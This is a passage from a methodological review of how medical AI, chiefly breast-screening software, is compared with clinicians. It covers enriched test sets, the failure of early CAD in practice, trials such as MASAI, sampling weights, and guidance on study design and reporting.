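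There is little evidence that test scores become less informative as the share of cancers approaches half. With actual cancer diagnoses as the standard, the two sets with 30 cancers gave correlations of 0.38 and −0.51 for sensitivity, from only 11 and 15 radiologists. Miglioretti and colleagues think it reasonable that obvious cancers, which nearly everyone finds, do little to separate good readers from poor ones. They find it less clear why having fewer cancers should help.

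Chance also limits how high such a correlation can go. For the first four sets, the researchers estimated each radiologist's clinical sensitivity from an average of 26 cancers. Suppose that radiologists' true sensitivities average 85%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and that each radiologist's true sensitivity is the same on the test as at work. With 26 cancers at work and 15 on the test, the measured correlation would still be about 0.5. The 0.46 is therefore compatible with a test that ranks radiologists very well, though its interval is wide enough to include a test that ranks them poorly.

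A much larger English dataset covers 452 readers who had each interpreted at least 4,500 screening mammograms in three years and taken at least five PERFORMS tests. Their test results correlated with their results in practice at 0.18 for the cancer detection rate, 0.15 for the recall rate and 0.26 for PPV. These correlations were statistically significant but low, again partly because of chance, since 4,500 mammograms yield only about 35 detected cancers. In practice, the 56 readers who had scored unusually badly on at least one test detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. The tests can identify a group that does slightly worse, but they only weakly predict how an individual reader will perform. The correlations were higher among 41 radiologists in New South Wales, at 0.44 to 0.55 between test sensitivity and three measures of cancer detection in practice.

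Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, used a different design and reached a more encouraging conclusion. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported in the previous five years. Agreement between their old and new decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 in their usual workplace and 0.73 in a laboratory. It was 0.69 when they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, and agreement between their two readings was 0.77, which is a realistic upper limit for the other scores.

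This scale, Kendall's W, makes agreement look higher than a correlation does. For two readings, W is about (1 + r)/2, where r is the rank correlation, so two unrelated readings have a W of 0.5. A W of 0.72 corresponds to an r of 0.44, and the ceiling of 0.77 to an r of 0.54. The two studies also addressed different questions. Soh and colleagues found that a reader's decisions on the same mammograms change only a little more between clinic and test than between two identical tests. Miglioretti and colleagues asked whether the radiologists who do best on a test also do best at work, where they see different patients.

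Soh and colleagues also found higher sensitivity on the tests than in the original reports, but the difference was not significant. Some increase was likely anyway, because up to half the cancers in each set were ones the same reader had originally missed.

A test used to compare clinicians with a model must do more than rank them correctly, because researchers compare the model with the clinicians' actual sensitivity and specificity. In the American study, clinicians' average sensitivity was 69% on the tests and 87% at work, and their average specificity was 74% on the tests and 91% at work. The tests' harder cases probably explain much of this. On the same mammograms, the test readings were about as sensitive as the original clinical readings, and their specificity was higher (62–69% compared with 47–62%). At Karolinska, specificity was 31 percentage points lower in the reader study than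 in the clinic. Because test scores can be higher or lower than clinical ones, there is no standard correction for converting a test score into a clinical one.

### The first mammography software

In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography. CAD programs mark spots with features associated with cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to follow them up.

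The early evidence came from selected cases. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found at a later screening exam. Panels of radiologists reviewed them blind and judged that 115 had warranted a recall. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked the cancer in 89 of these. If radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 95%. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, estimated that CAD would raise radiologists' sensitivity from 75.4% to 91.4%.

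American clinics adopted CAD software quickly after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

Results from practice were much less encouraging. Seven of 43 facilities in three states introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

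Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when digital images were replacing film and radiologists had more experience with the software:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

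The radiologists were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so differences between clinics could hide a small benefit. But 107 of them worked both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%, compared with 89.6% without). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. They also cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software did not mark them.

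False marks help explain why CAD's early promise did not hold up. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss thousands of others. The task is much easier in a balanced set. Suppose that radiologists reading 100 cases find 40 of the 50 cancers unaided, and CAD reveals eight more. At two to four false marks per mammogram, the set contains 200 to 400 false marks, or 25 to 50 for each useful one. The ratio in the clinic is about 80 times as high.

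At least one reader study got this right. Lehman and colleagues mention a later study, using mammograms from the DMIST trial, that measured radiologists' own decisions and found that CAD had no effect on them. The early estimates were wrong mainly because they counted the cancers that the software marked and assumed that radiologists would act on the marks.

CAD also did better when it replaced a second reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial with 31,057 women, one reader with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it detected 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9%, compared with 3.4%).

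### From accuracy to patient benefit

Software can succeed at one stage on the way to helping patients and fail at the next:

| Step | Question | Older CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone accuracy | How well does the software do on a test set? | Marked 77% of the cancers that panels thought radiologists should have caught |
| Accuracy in the intended population | How well does it do on patients as they arrive? | Thousands of false marks for each cancer that radiologists would otherwise miss |
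| Effect on clinicians' decisions | Do clinicians decide better with it? | No clear gain over a single reader without CAD |
| Effect on outcomes | Are patients better off? | Unlikely, if clinicians find no more cancers |

A study that compares a model with clinicians on a balanced subset tests stand-alone accuracy. If the clinicians use the model while they read, the study also estimates the model's effect on their decisions under laboratory conditions.

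Most early research on deep learning measured only stand-alone accuracy. In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu's team reviewed 82 studies of deep learning in medical imaging and found that only 14 had tested the model and clinicians on the same external cases. In those studies, the pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the clinicians. In 2020, Myura Nagendran's team examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians. Only nine were prospective and six took place in a real clinical setting, and the median number of experts in the comparison group was four. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts reported that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians.

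### Software on ordinary patients

A 2021 review of breast-screening AI, led by Karoline Freeman, came close to directly testing whether small studies predict the results of large ones. Five small studies either compared AI with radiologists reading a test set in a laboratory or tested it as an aid to them. These studies included 1,086 women, of whom 520 (48%) had cancer. All five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist. Three larger studies compared 36 systems with the original screening decisions for 79,910 women, and 34 of the systems were less accurate than a single radiologist.

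The two groups of studies did not test the same systems, which may partly explain this apparent near-total reversal. The larger studies were also somewhat biased towards the radiologists, because a woman flagged only by the AI usually had no biopsy at the time. A cancer that only the AI had found could therefore count as a false alarm unless it was diagnosed during follow-up.

Newer systems have done better. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening exams, excluding sets with more than 10% cancers unless the results had been reweighted to a normal prevalence. Screening with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as conventional screening (interval 0.96 to 1.07), and recalls did not change overall. When AI decided which mammograms needed fewer readers, or none, radiologists' initial readings fell by 44%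 to 70%. Most of the studies simulated the new workflow on old mammograms, so they are better evidence of accuracy in the intended population than of how radiologists would respond to the software.

One exception is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists assessed the same 55,581 women as they came for screening. AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women and the two radiologists found 4.50, so AI met the study's test for non-inferiority. The recall rate was 1.55% with AI alone and 2.93% with the two radiologists. Radiologists still discussed the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone. The detection rates don't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

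The latest broad review, *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), covers 31 studies and more than two million exams. It reports that AI is broadly comparable to radiologists, but that enriched datasets and incomplete follow-up of later cancers still make this conclusion less certain.

*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) describes a skin-cancer trial from Australia and Austria that included both a balanced set and a low-prevalence one. Doctors and a smartphone AI assessed the same patients' moles and other pigmented spots. In the first part, they diagnosed 172 suspicious lesions, of which 84 (49%) were malignant, according to Belli (2023). The second part covered treatment decisions for 5,696 lesions in 66 high-risk patients, and 18 of those lesions (0.3%) were malignant.

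One of the algorithms came within 1.2 percentage points of the specialists' accuracy in diagnosing suspicious lesions and did significantly better than novices, according to HealthDay's *AI accurate in diagnosing suspicious skin lesions* (2023). The specialists did better on treatment decisions. MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI* reports that the AI tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would.

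The second group contains 5,678 benign lesions, so a false alarm rate one percentage point higher means 57 more unnecessary removals, nearly one per patient. Prevalence doesn't explain the whole contrast, because naming a lesion and deciding whether to remove it are different tasks. Still, anyone who had seen only the results from the half-malignant group would have expected the AI to match specialists in routine monitoring. The trial tested accuracy in the intended population but did not measure whether doctors made better decisions with the app.

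### MASAI: radiologists working with AI

The most important evidence on the later steps comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Transpara also displayed marks on mammograms with scores of 8 or more.

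MASAI therefore tested a way of organising radiologists' work and did not compare a model with radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram, but the software still had considerable influence, because radiologists were to recall the 1% of women it rated as highest risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
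| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = .031). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. They are closer to an outcome that matters to patients, because some of them should have been caught earlier by screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12% as an established reduction, which goes beyond the evidence. The trial does show non-inferiority, because the 18% upper bound is below the 20% increase that its researchers had set as the limit.

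The higher sensitivity is also less direct evidence of benefit than it may seem. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which are less dangerous on average. With the older CAD, Lehman and colleagues found that detection rose for in-situ cancers but not for invasive ones.

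The software also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. This would matter to a clinic that can't find enough radiologists, even if the cancer detection rate were equal.

A comparison of AI with a single radiologist would not have predicted this success. In Elhakim and colleagues' Danish study, the same version of Transpara was less sensitive than the first radiologist at equal specificity, although it could replace that radiologist in a team. In MASAI, Transpara may also have helped by directing a second radiologist to the right mammograms.

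### Pulmonary embolism: four hundred radiologists over several years

Trials and reader studies rarely last long enough to show how clinicians change as they get used to software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and highlights the suspicious region.

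Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become less critical of it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. They contrast their results with an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave AI too little weight when reading chest X-rays. Participants in a reader study who are new to a program probably use it more as the radiologists did in the first year, so the study may not predict how they will use it later.

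The averages also hid large differences between radiologists, some of whom rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. A reader study with five participants could easily draw most of them from one end of this range.

Patients' death rates at 30 days, 90 days and one year were roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. The stable death rates are mildly reassuring about safety, but a modest benefit would be too small to detect. Pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and less than 10% of treated patients. If one scan in ten shows a clot and AI helps radiologists find 5% more of them, then among 1,000 patients there would be five more diagnoses and about one fewer death, a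 change of 0.1 percentage points. If 10% of patients die within the follow-up period and half the scans were done before the AI was introduced, the standard error of the difference is almost 0.2 points, nearly twice the expected change.

Few studies test models in clinical use. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI research concentrates on diagnosis and prognosis and neglects what happens to patients after treatment. They compare this with clinical trials before the 1990s, which often measured a substance in the blood when the question was whether patients lived longer. More accurate diagnosis helps patients only if doctors act on it and have a treatment that works.

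### How well did the test sets predict?

The older CAD programs are the clearest example of overstated results, because their estimated gain of 16 percentage points in sensitivity did not appear in clinical practice. The small studies in Freeman's review are weaker evidence of overstatement, because nobody later studied the same five systems in screening.

Other systems did well on enriched sets and later in practice. In 2019, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz's team had 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer, with and without an earlier version of Transpara. The radiologists' sensitivity was 86% with the software and 83% without it, and their specificity was 79% with it and 77% without it. MASAI later found a larger gain in sensitivity, though it also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. The reader study predicted that radiologists would do better with the software,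 but not how much better.

ScreenTrustCAD used Lunit's Insight MMG, the program that Chen and colleagues had tested on PERFORMS. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the program raised about half as many false alarms as the readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone led to about half as many recalls as the two radiologists. The similar ratios may be a coincidence, since the first study compared the program with single readers on difficult cases, while ScreenTrustCAD compared it with two radiologists in ordinary screening. But the program's advantage in specificity also appeared outside the test set.

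The Karolinska reader study is a counterexample among modern systems. AI advice made its radiologists less sensitive and more specific, whereas in MASAI sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same. The programs' thresholds and the radiologists' instructions differed between the two studies, and the Karolinska readers started with unusually low specificity.

We can't estimate from these examples how often a good result on a balanced subset is repeated in clinical use. Hospitals and companies are more likely to run a large trial of a system they already expect to succeed, and if a program beat clinicians on 200 cases but then failed in a pilot, the failure may never be published. Even fewer systems outside breast screening have results from both a test set and a clinic. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, scored much higher than physicians on simulated cases but has no published results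 with patients.

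## How can a fairer comparison be designed and reported?

A study team makes most of the choices that bias a comparison before any clinician reads a case. Many of the fixes take little effort, but the team has to make them at the start, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how many cases the archive held or which threshold the model would have had.

### From the clinical decision to the draw

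The team should first write down the decision that the study is meant to inform. A specific question, such as "Should this program replace the first of two readers in our screening clinic?", determines which patients belong in the study, which clinicians the model should be compared with and roughly how many false alarms are tolerable. "Is the model as good as radiologists?" is too vague to guide these choices.

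*QUADAS-3* (2026), the current version of a widely used tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic tests, introduced the "ideal test accuracy trial", the trial that would best answer the reviewers' question. Reviewers describe this trial before they assess any study. A study team can do the same and then list every way in which the study it can afford will differ. For the screening clinic, the ideal trial would include every woman who attends, give the radiologists her earlier mammograms and follow everyone for two years. A balanced subset can keep the earlier mammograms and the follow-up, so the team needs a reason for dropping either.

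The next step is to define the archive, for example all 10,000 women the clinic screened in a certain period. Sampling positives and negatives from a defined group is a nested case-control design. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* recommends this design for rare diseases and for costly tests, and a clinician's reading time is costly. Researchers need to know the size of the group. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that they can't work out predictive values if they collect positives and negatives from routine databases without knowing how many patients they came from.

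The team then divides the archive into strata, draws cases at random from each, and records how many cases were available and how many it drew. The strata must be based on information that exists for every case, such as the scanner, the hospital or the category in the original report. A panel's opinion of which cases are hard can be used only if the panel has looked at the whole archive. The FDA permits adding extra difficult cases, which it calls stress testing, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them.

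### Sampling weights

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 women have cancer, and the team draws 50 of them and 50 of the 9,900 others. A case's sampling weight is the number available in its stratum divided by the number drawn:

weight of a positive = 100/50 = 2

weight of a negative = 9,900/50 = 198.

One missed cancer in the subset therefore stands for two women, and one false alarm stands for 198. A reader who finds 42 of the 50 cancers and raises five false alarms has a PPV of 89% in the subset. After weighting, the counts become 84 true positives and 990 false positives, and the PPV falls to 7.8%. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, because every case within a class has the same weight.

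They do change when the weights differ within a class. Suppose the team had drawn 25 hard negatives and 25 easy ones from an archive in which 5% of the negatives are hard, and that a radiologist gets 15 of the hard ones and all the easy ones right:

| | In archive | Drawn | Weight | False alarms in subset | Women they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | 495 | 25 | 19.8 | 10 | 198 |
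| Easy negatives | 9,405 | 25 | 376.2 | 0 | 0 |

The raw specificity is 40/50, or 80%, and the weighted specificity is 1 − 198/9,900, or 98%. This same correction reversed the ranking of the invented radiologist and the invented model earlier. AUC can also be weighted, by weighting each pair of a positive and a negative case by the product of their weights.

Weighting makes the specificity estimate less precise. A single false alarm on an easy negative would represent 376 women and lower the estimate from 98% to 94%. Even with no false alarms on 25 easy negatives, the true false alarm rate on such cases could be as high as 11%, which would put the specificity at about 87%. If the radiologist's true false alarm rates were 40% on hard cases and 1% on easy ones, the most precise split of 50 negatives would be about 10 hard and 40 easy. Drawing more hard cases makes sense only if the team also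 wants to know how readers perform on them.

The model's results need no weighting, because the model can process all 10,000 mammograms. The team can also check the sample by calculating the model's weighted specificity from the 50 sampled negatives and comparing it with the model's specificity on all 9,900. A difference too large to be due to chance suggests a mistake in the sampling or the weights.

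Leaving the weights out can bias even a measure of ranking. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* tested a breast cancer risk model on a Dutch cohort and on nested case-control samples drawn from it. The C-index, a measure similar to AUC for predictions of when an event happens, was 0.65 in the full cohort and 0.61 in the unmatched samples without weights. With weights, the samples' C-index was close to the full cohort's.

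### What weighting can't repair

Weighting corrects the proportions of cases but does not change the readers' answers. If readers call more cases positive because half the set is positive, the weighted result will still include that change. Weighting would not have brought the specificity of the radiologists in the Karolinska study any closer to that of the original screeners. It also cannot correct answers that would have been different with an earlier mammogram or a colleague's opinion.

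Weighting also cannot restore types of case that the team never sampled. If the researchers drop 300 women because their diagnoses are uncertain, no case in the subset represents them, and the weighted figures describe a clinic without such patients. The researchers should report how many women they dropped and calculate how far the result could move if the model or the clinicians had got most of them wrong.

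### Fixing the model and briefing the readers

The team should fix the model's threshold before the test, using separate data and the prevalence expected in the clinic. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested commercial MRI software at a cut-off of 3.5, chosen in advance, and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67% in 252 men from six sites. With a general-purpose model, the team also needs to fix the version, settings and prompt wording in advance. Otherwise, they could try several of each and keep whichever works best on the test cases.

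Repeated use of a test set can undo this precaution, because developers gradually learn what does well on it. The FDA discourages reuse, but says companies that do reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing database, limit how often any case appears and keep individual results from the developers. Organisers of the PI-CAI challenge on prostate MRI used hidden test data, which serves the same purpose.

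Clinicians should get the information they would have when making the decision in practice. A team that also wants to compare the model and clinicians on the image alone can have clinicians read each case twice, once with the rest of the record and once without it. The FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between readings of the same case and randomising the order of conditions, so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Clinicians also need a few practice cases from outside the test set, especially if they have to use an unfamiliar rating scale.

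Telling readers the approximate share of positives still seems better than leaving them to guess, and the paper should quote the instructions they received. Researchers could also lower that share, but a set with 50 positives needs 450 negatives to reach 10% prevalence, which means five times as much reading as a balanced set. The results of Gallas and colleagues suggest that lowering prevalence would bring specificity only a small part of the way back to its level in the clinic. Restoring the earlier mammograms would probably be a better use of the readers' time.

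### Planning the analysis and reporting the counts

An MRMC calculation should set the number of readers and cases, and the protocol should name the main measure and the result that would count as success. If the cases are weighted, the analysis must use the weights, for instance by resampling cases separately within each stratum. The FDA also wants confidence intervals to include uncertainty about the true diagnoses where it matters. Comparisons between AI and clinicians can be planned this way. For example, *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that the organisers of PI-CAI registered a protocol whose main aim was to test whether AI was non-inferior to a panel of radiologists.

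A paper should include a table that gives, for each stratum, the number of cases in the archive, the number drawn, and how many of those drawn the model and each reader called positive. Anyone can then recalculate the result for a clinic with a different prevalence or a different share of hard cases, which they couldn't do from an overall accuracy figure. A file with the model's and every reader's answer to each case is even more useful, because it also shows where the model and the clinicians disagreed.

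### Other designs and what they cost

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced subset | How well each side tells the sampled cases apart | Hours per reader | Behaviour at work |
| Consecutive cases | The same, with the natural prevalence and case mix | Weeks per reader if the disease is rare | The pressures and resources of the job |
| Original clinical reads | Decisions that clinicians made about real patients | Collecting records and follow-up | The truth about patients nobody investigated |
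| Test cases inserted into routine work | Decisions at work on cases with known diagnoses | Months of cooperation from a clinic | Differences between individual clinicians |
| Silent running | The model's performance on patients as they arrive | Installation, monitoring and follow-up | How clinicians respond to the model |
| Randomised trial | The effect on decisions and patients | Often years and thousands of patients | Why the effect occurred |

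Consecutive cases are the obvious choice when the condition is common. If 30% of patients have it, 170 consecutive cases contain about 50 positives, and the team avoids most of the problems caused by selecting cases.

Original clinical reads cost little to collect and reflect everything the clinicians knew. Using them instead of a study panel may change the result considerably. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared software with the radiologists who had originally reported the scans with the support of a multidisciplinary team. The radiologists' AUC was 0.95, and the software's was 0.91. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that the best AI in PI-CAI also had an AUC of 0.91, but the pooled radiologists on the study panel had 0.86. The two comparisons also differed in the software, the patients and how the scans were rated, so the use of original reads or a panel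 may explain only part of the contrast.

Using clinical reads introduces another bias, because the clinicians' decisions determine who gets the reference test. The first of these studies assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy were free of significant cancer, which favours the radiologists in the same way as in Freeman's review. Including only men who had a biopsy creates the opposite problem. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared AI with routine reads in 959 such men, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. Specificity was 20.9% for the radiologists and 37.2% for the AI. Both figures come from the 129 men without significant cancer, all of whom had raised enough suspicion of cancer to get a biopsy, so they don't show how often healthy men would get a false alarm.

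Inserting test cases avoids this because the researchers already know the diagnosis, but it is slow. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, nine months of inserted cases gave only about eight readings per radiologist. That is enough to estimate how a practice performs overall, but far too little to assess individual radiologists.

In silent running, or shadow mode, a hospital runs the model on new patients without showing anyone the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that ran chest X-ray software this way and used the results to choose its settings. Silent running also tests practical matters that a reader study skips, such as whether the model can open the hospital's files and how long it takes. If the team also collects the clinicians' ordinary decisions, it can compare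 them with the model's output on the same patients, at the natural prevalence of disease. *High Time for Pathology AI* (November 2026) stresses that silent running can't show whether the model would save time or change decisions. And if only the model flags a patient, the team has to wait for a later diagnosis to find out whether the model was right.

Only a trial in which clinicians use the model can measure its effect on patients. Such trials are expensive, so *AI as an intervention* recommends silent running as an earlier step. A sensible sequence would be a reader study, then a silent run, then a randomised trial for systems that pass both.

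### When a balanced subset is the right tool

A balanced subset works best for comparing two ways of reading the same cases, such as with and without software, or MRI with and without contrast dye, because much of the distortion from laboratory reading conditions then affects both results. AUC is a good main measure because it is insensitive to shifts in readers' threshold for calling a case positive. In VIPER, the comparison of film with digital mammography gave similar results regardless of the share of cancers.

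This protection is incomplete. The FDA warns that if software helps most with difficult cases, a set full of difficult cases will exaggerate its benefit. Sensitivity and specificity are also less protected than AUC. With software, the Karolinska readers regained specificity that the original screeners had never lost.

Balanced subsets are also useful for studying rare types of case, such as the misplaced breathing tubes in Güzel and colleagues' study, and for deciding early whether a model is worth testing in a more expensive study. A model that performs clearly worse than clinicians working without their usual information probably isn't ready to replace them. Other designs are better for estimating false alarms in screening or choosing a threshold for the clinic.

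### What the guidance covers

The FDA's 2022 guidance is the most detailed on reader studies, though it is not binding and applies to software that points out suspicious areas to a clinician. It excludes software for diagnosis and for triage, and the studies it describes usually compare the same clinicians with and without the software. Much of its advice also applies to comparing a model with clinicians. The FDA advises companies to justify the number of readers, describe their qualifications, choose readers who represent the eventual users, and exclude anyone who helped decide the true diagnoses. It also identifies the prevalence effect as a source of bias, which it calls "context bias".

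Academic papers have reporting checklists. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an established guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists what STARD-AI emphasises, including where the data came from, who labelled them, how the researchers tested the model on outside data, and fairness.

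Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated a 44-item list with a panel of 72 contributors. Under it, authors should state whether they took a consecutive, random or convenience series, why they chose their reference standard, how they chose the sample size, and which cases the model got wrong. None of the 44 headings mentions the clinicians compared with the model, and the items about people concern those who label the cases. A paper could therefore complete every item without reporting whether its radiologists could see earlier images or knew that half the cases were positive.

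A study can report every item on a checklist and still be unsound. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* tells reviewers not to use STARD to judge quality and refers them to tools such as QUADAS. In QUADAS-3, reviewers assess each estimate separately. This suits balanced subsets, because a study's AUC may be sound even when its PPV is useless. Reviewers look for bias in four areas, which the University of Bristol lists as participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

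A version for AI, QUADAS-AI, was still in development in July 2026, according to the review *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* did not use it in 2025 because it was a draft, but *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* used a tool under that name and reported high or unclear concerns about whether the patients were representative in 96% of its included studies. That fits the rest of the evidence on case selection, though a rating from an unfinished tool deserves some caution.

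These documents don't directly cover general-purpose models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, none of the guidelines it considered, including STARD-AI, directly applies to tests of off-the-shelf models.

### What papers leave out about people

AI researchers have started to write standards for measuring human performance in comparisons with models. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) recommended how to design, run and report human baselines, which are people's scores on the same test as a model. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

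*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there was no human baseline, they explain why. A medical paper could include the same details in one paragraph.

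Papers that compare models with people often leave out details of the human test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images, and found that 49 reported a human baseline. Of these, 28 didn't give the number of participants. One paper mentioned a time limit, and one mentioned the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the human tests may have been careful, but nobody can check without these details.

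They also measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then learned the question, they were right 66.9% of the time. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time. Thirteen of 20 models beat people under the first condition, and six did under the second. The difference should probably be smaller in a typical medical comparison, because these participants were ordinary volunteers and reader studies don't limit radiologists to 80 milliseconds. But the models and questions were the same in both conditions, and readers couldn't have told why the results differed if the paper had reported only "human accuracy".

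Kang and colleagues recommend giving participants the question first, unlimited viewing time, and the same items, answer options and scoring as the model. Where small details matter, participants should be able to zoom, or the paper should label their scores as limited by the display. Güzel and colleagues' radiologists read on laptops without zoom, so their scores would need that label.

### Questions to ask of a published comparison

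- Which clinical decision is the comparison meant to inform, and are these the clinicians who now make it?
- How many cases of each type were available, how many did the researchers draw, and did anyone's answers influence the choice?
- Who decided the true diagnoses, and what could they see?
- When did the researchers fix the model's version and threshold, and on which data?
- What could the clinicians see, look up or ask for, and what did they know about the share of positives?
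- How many false alarms would each side raise among 10,000 of the clinic's own patients?
- Does the confidence interval for the difference allow for other readers as well as other cases?
- How did clinicians do on the same cases at work?
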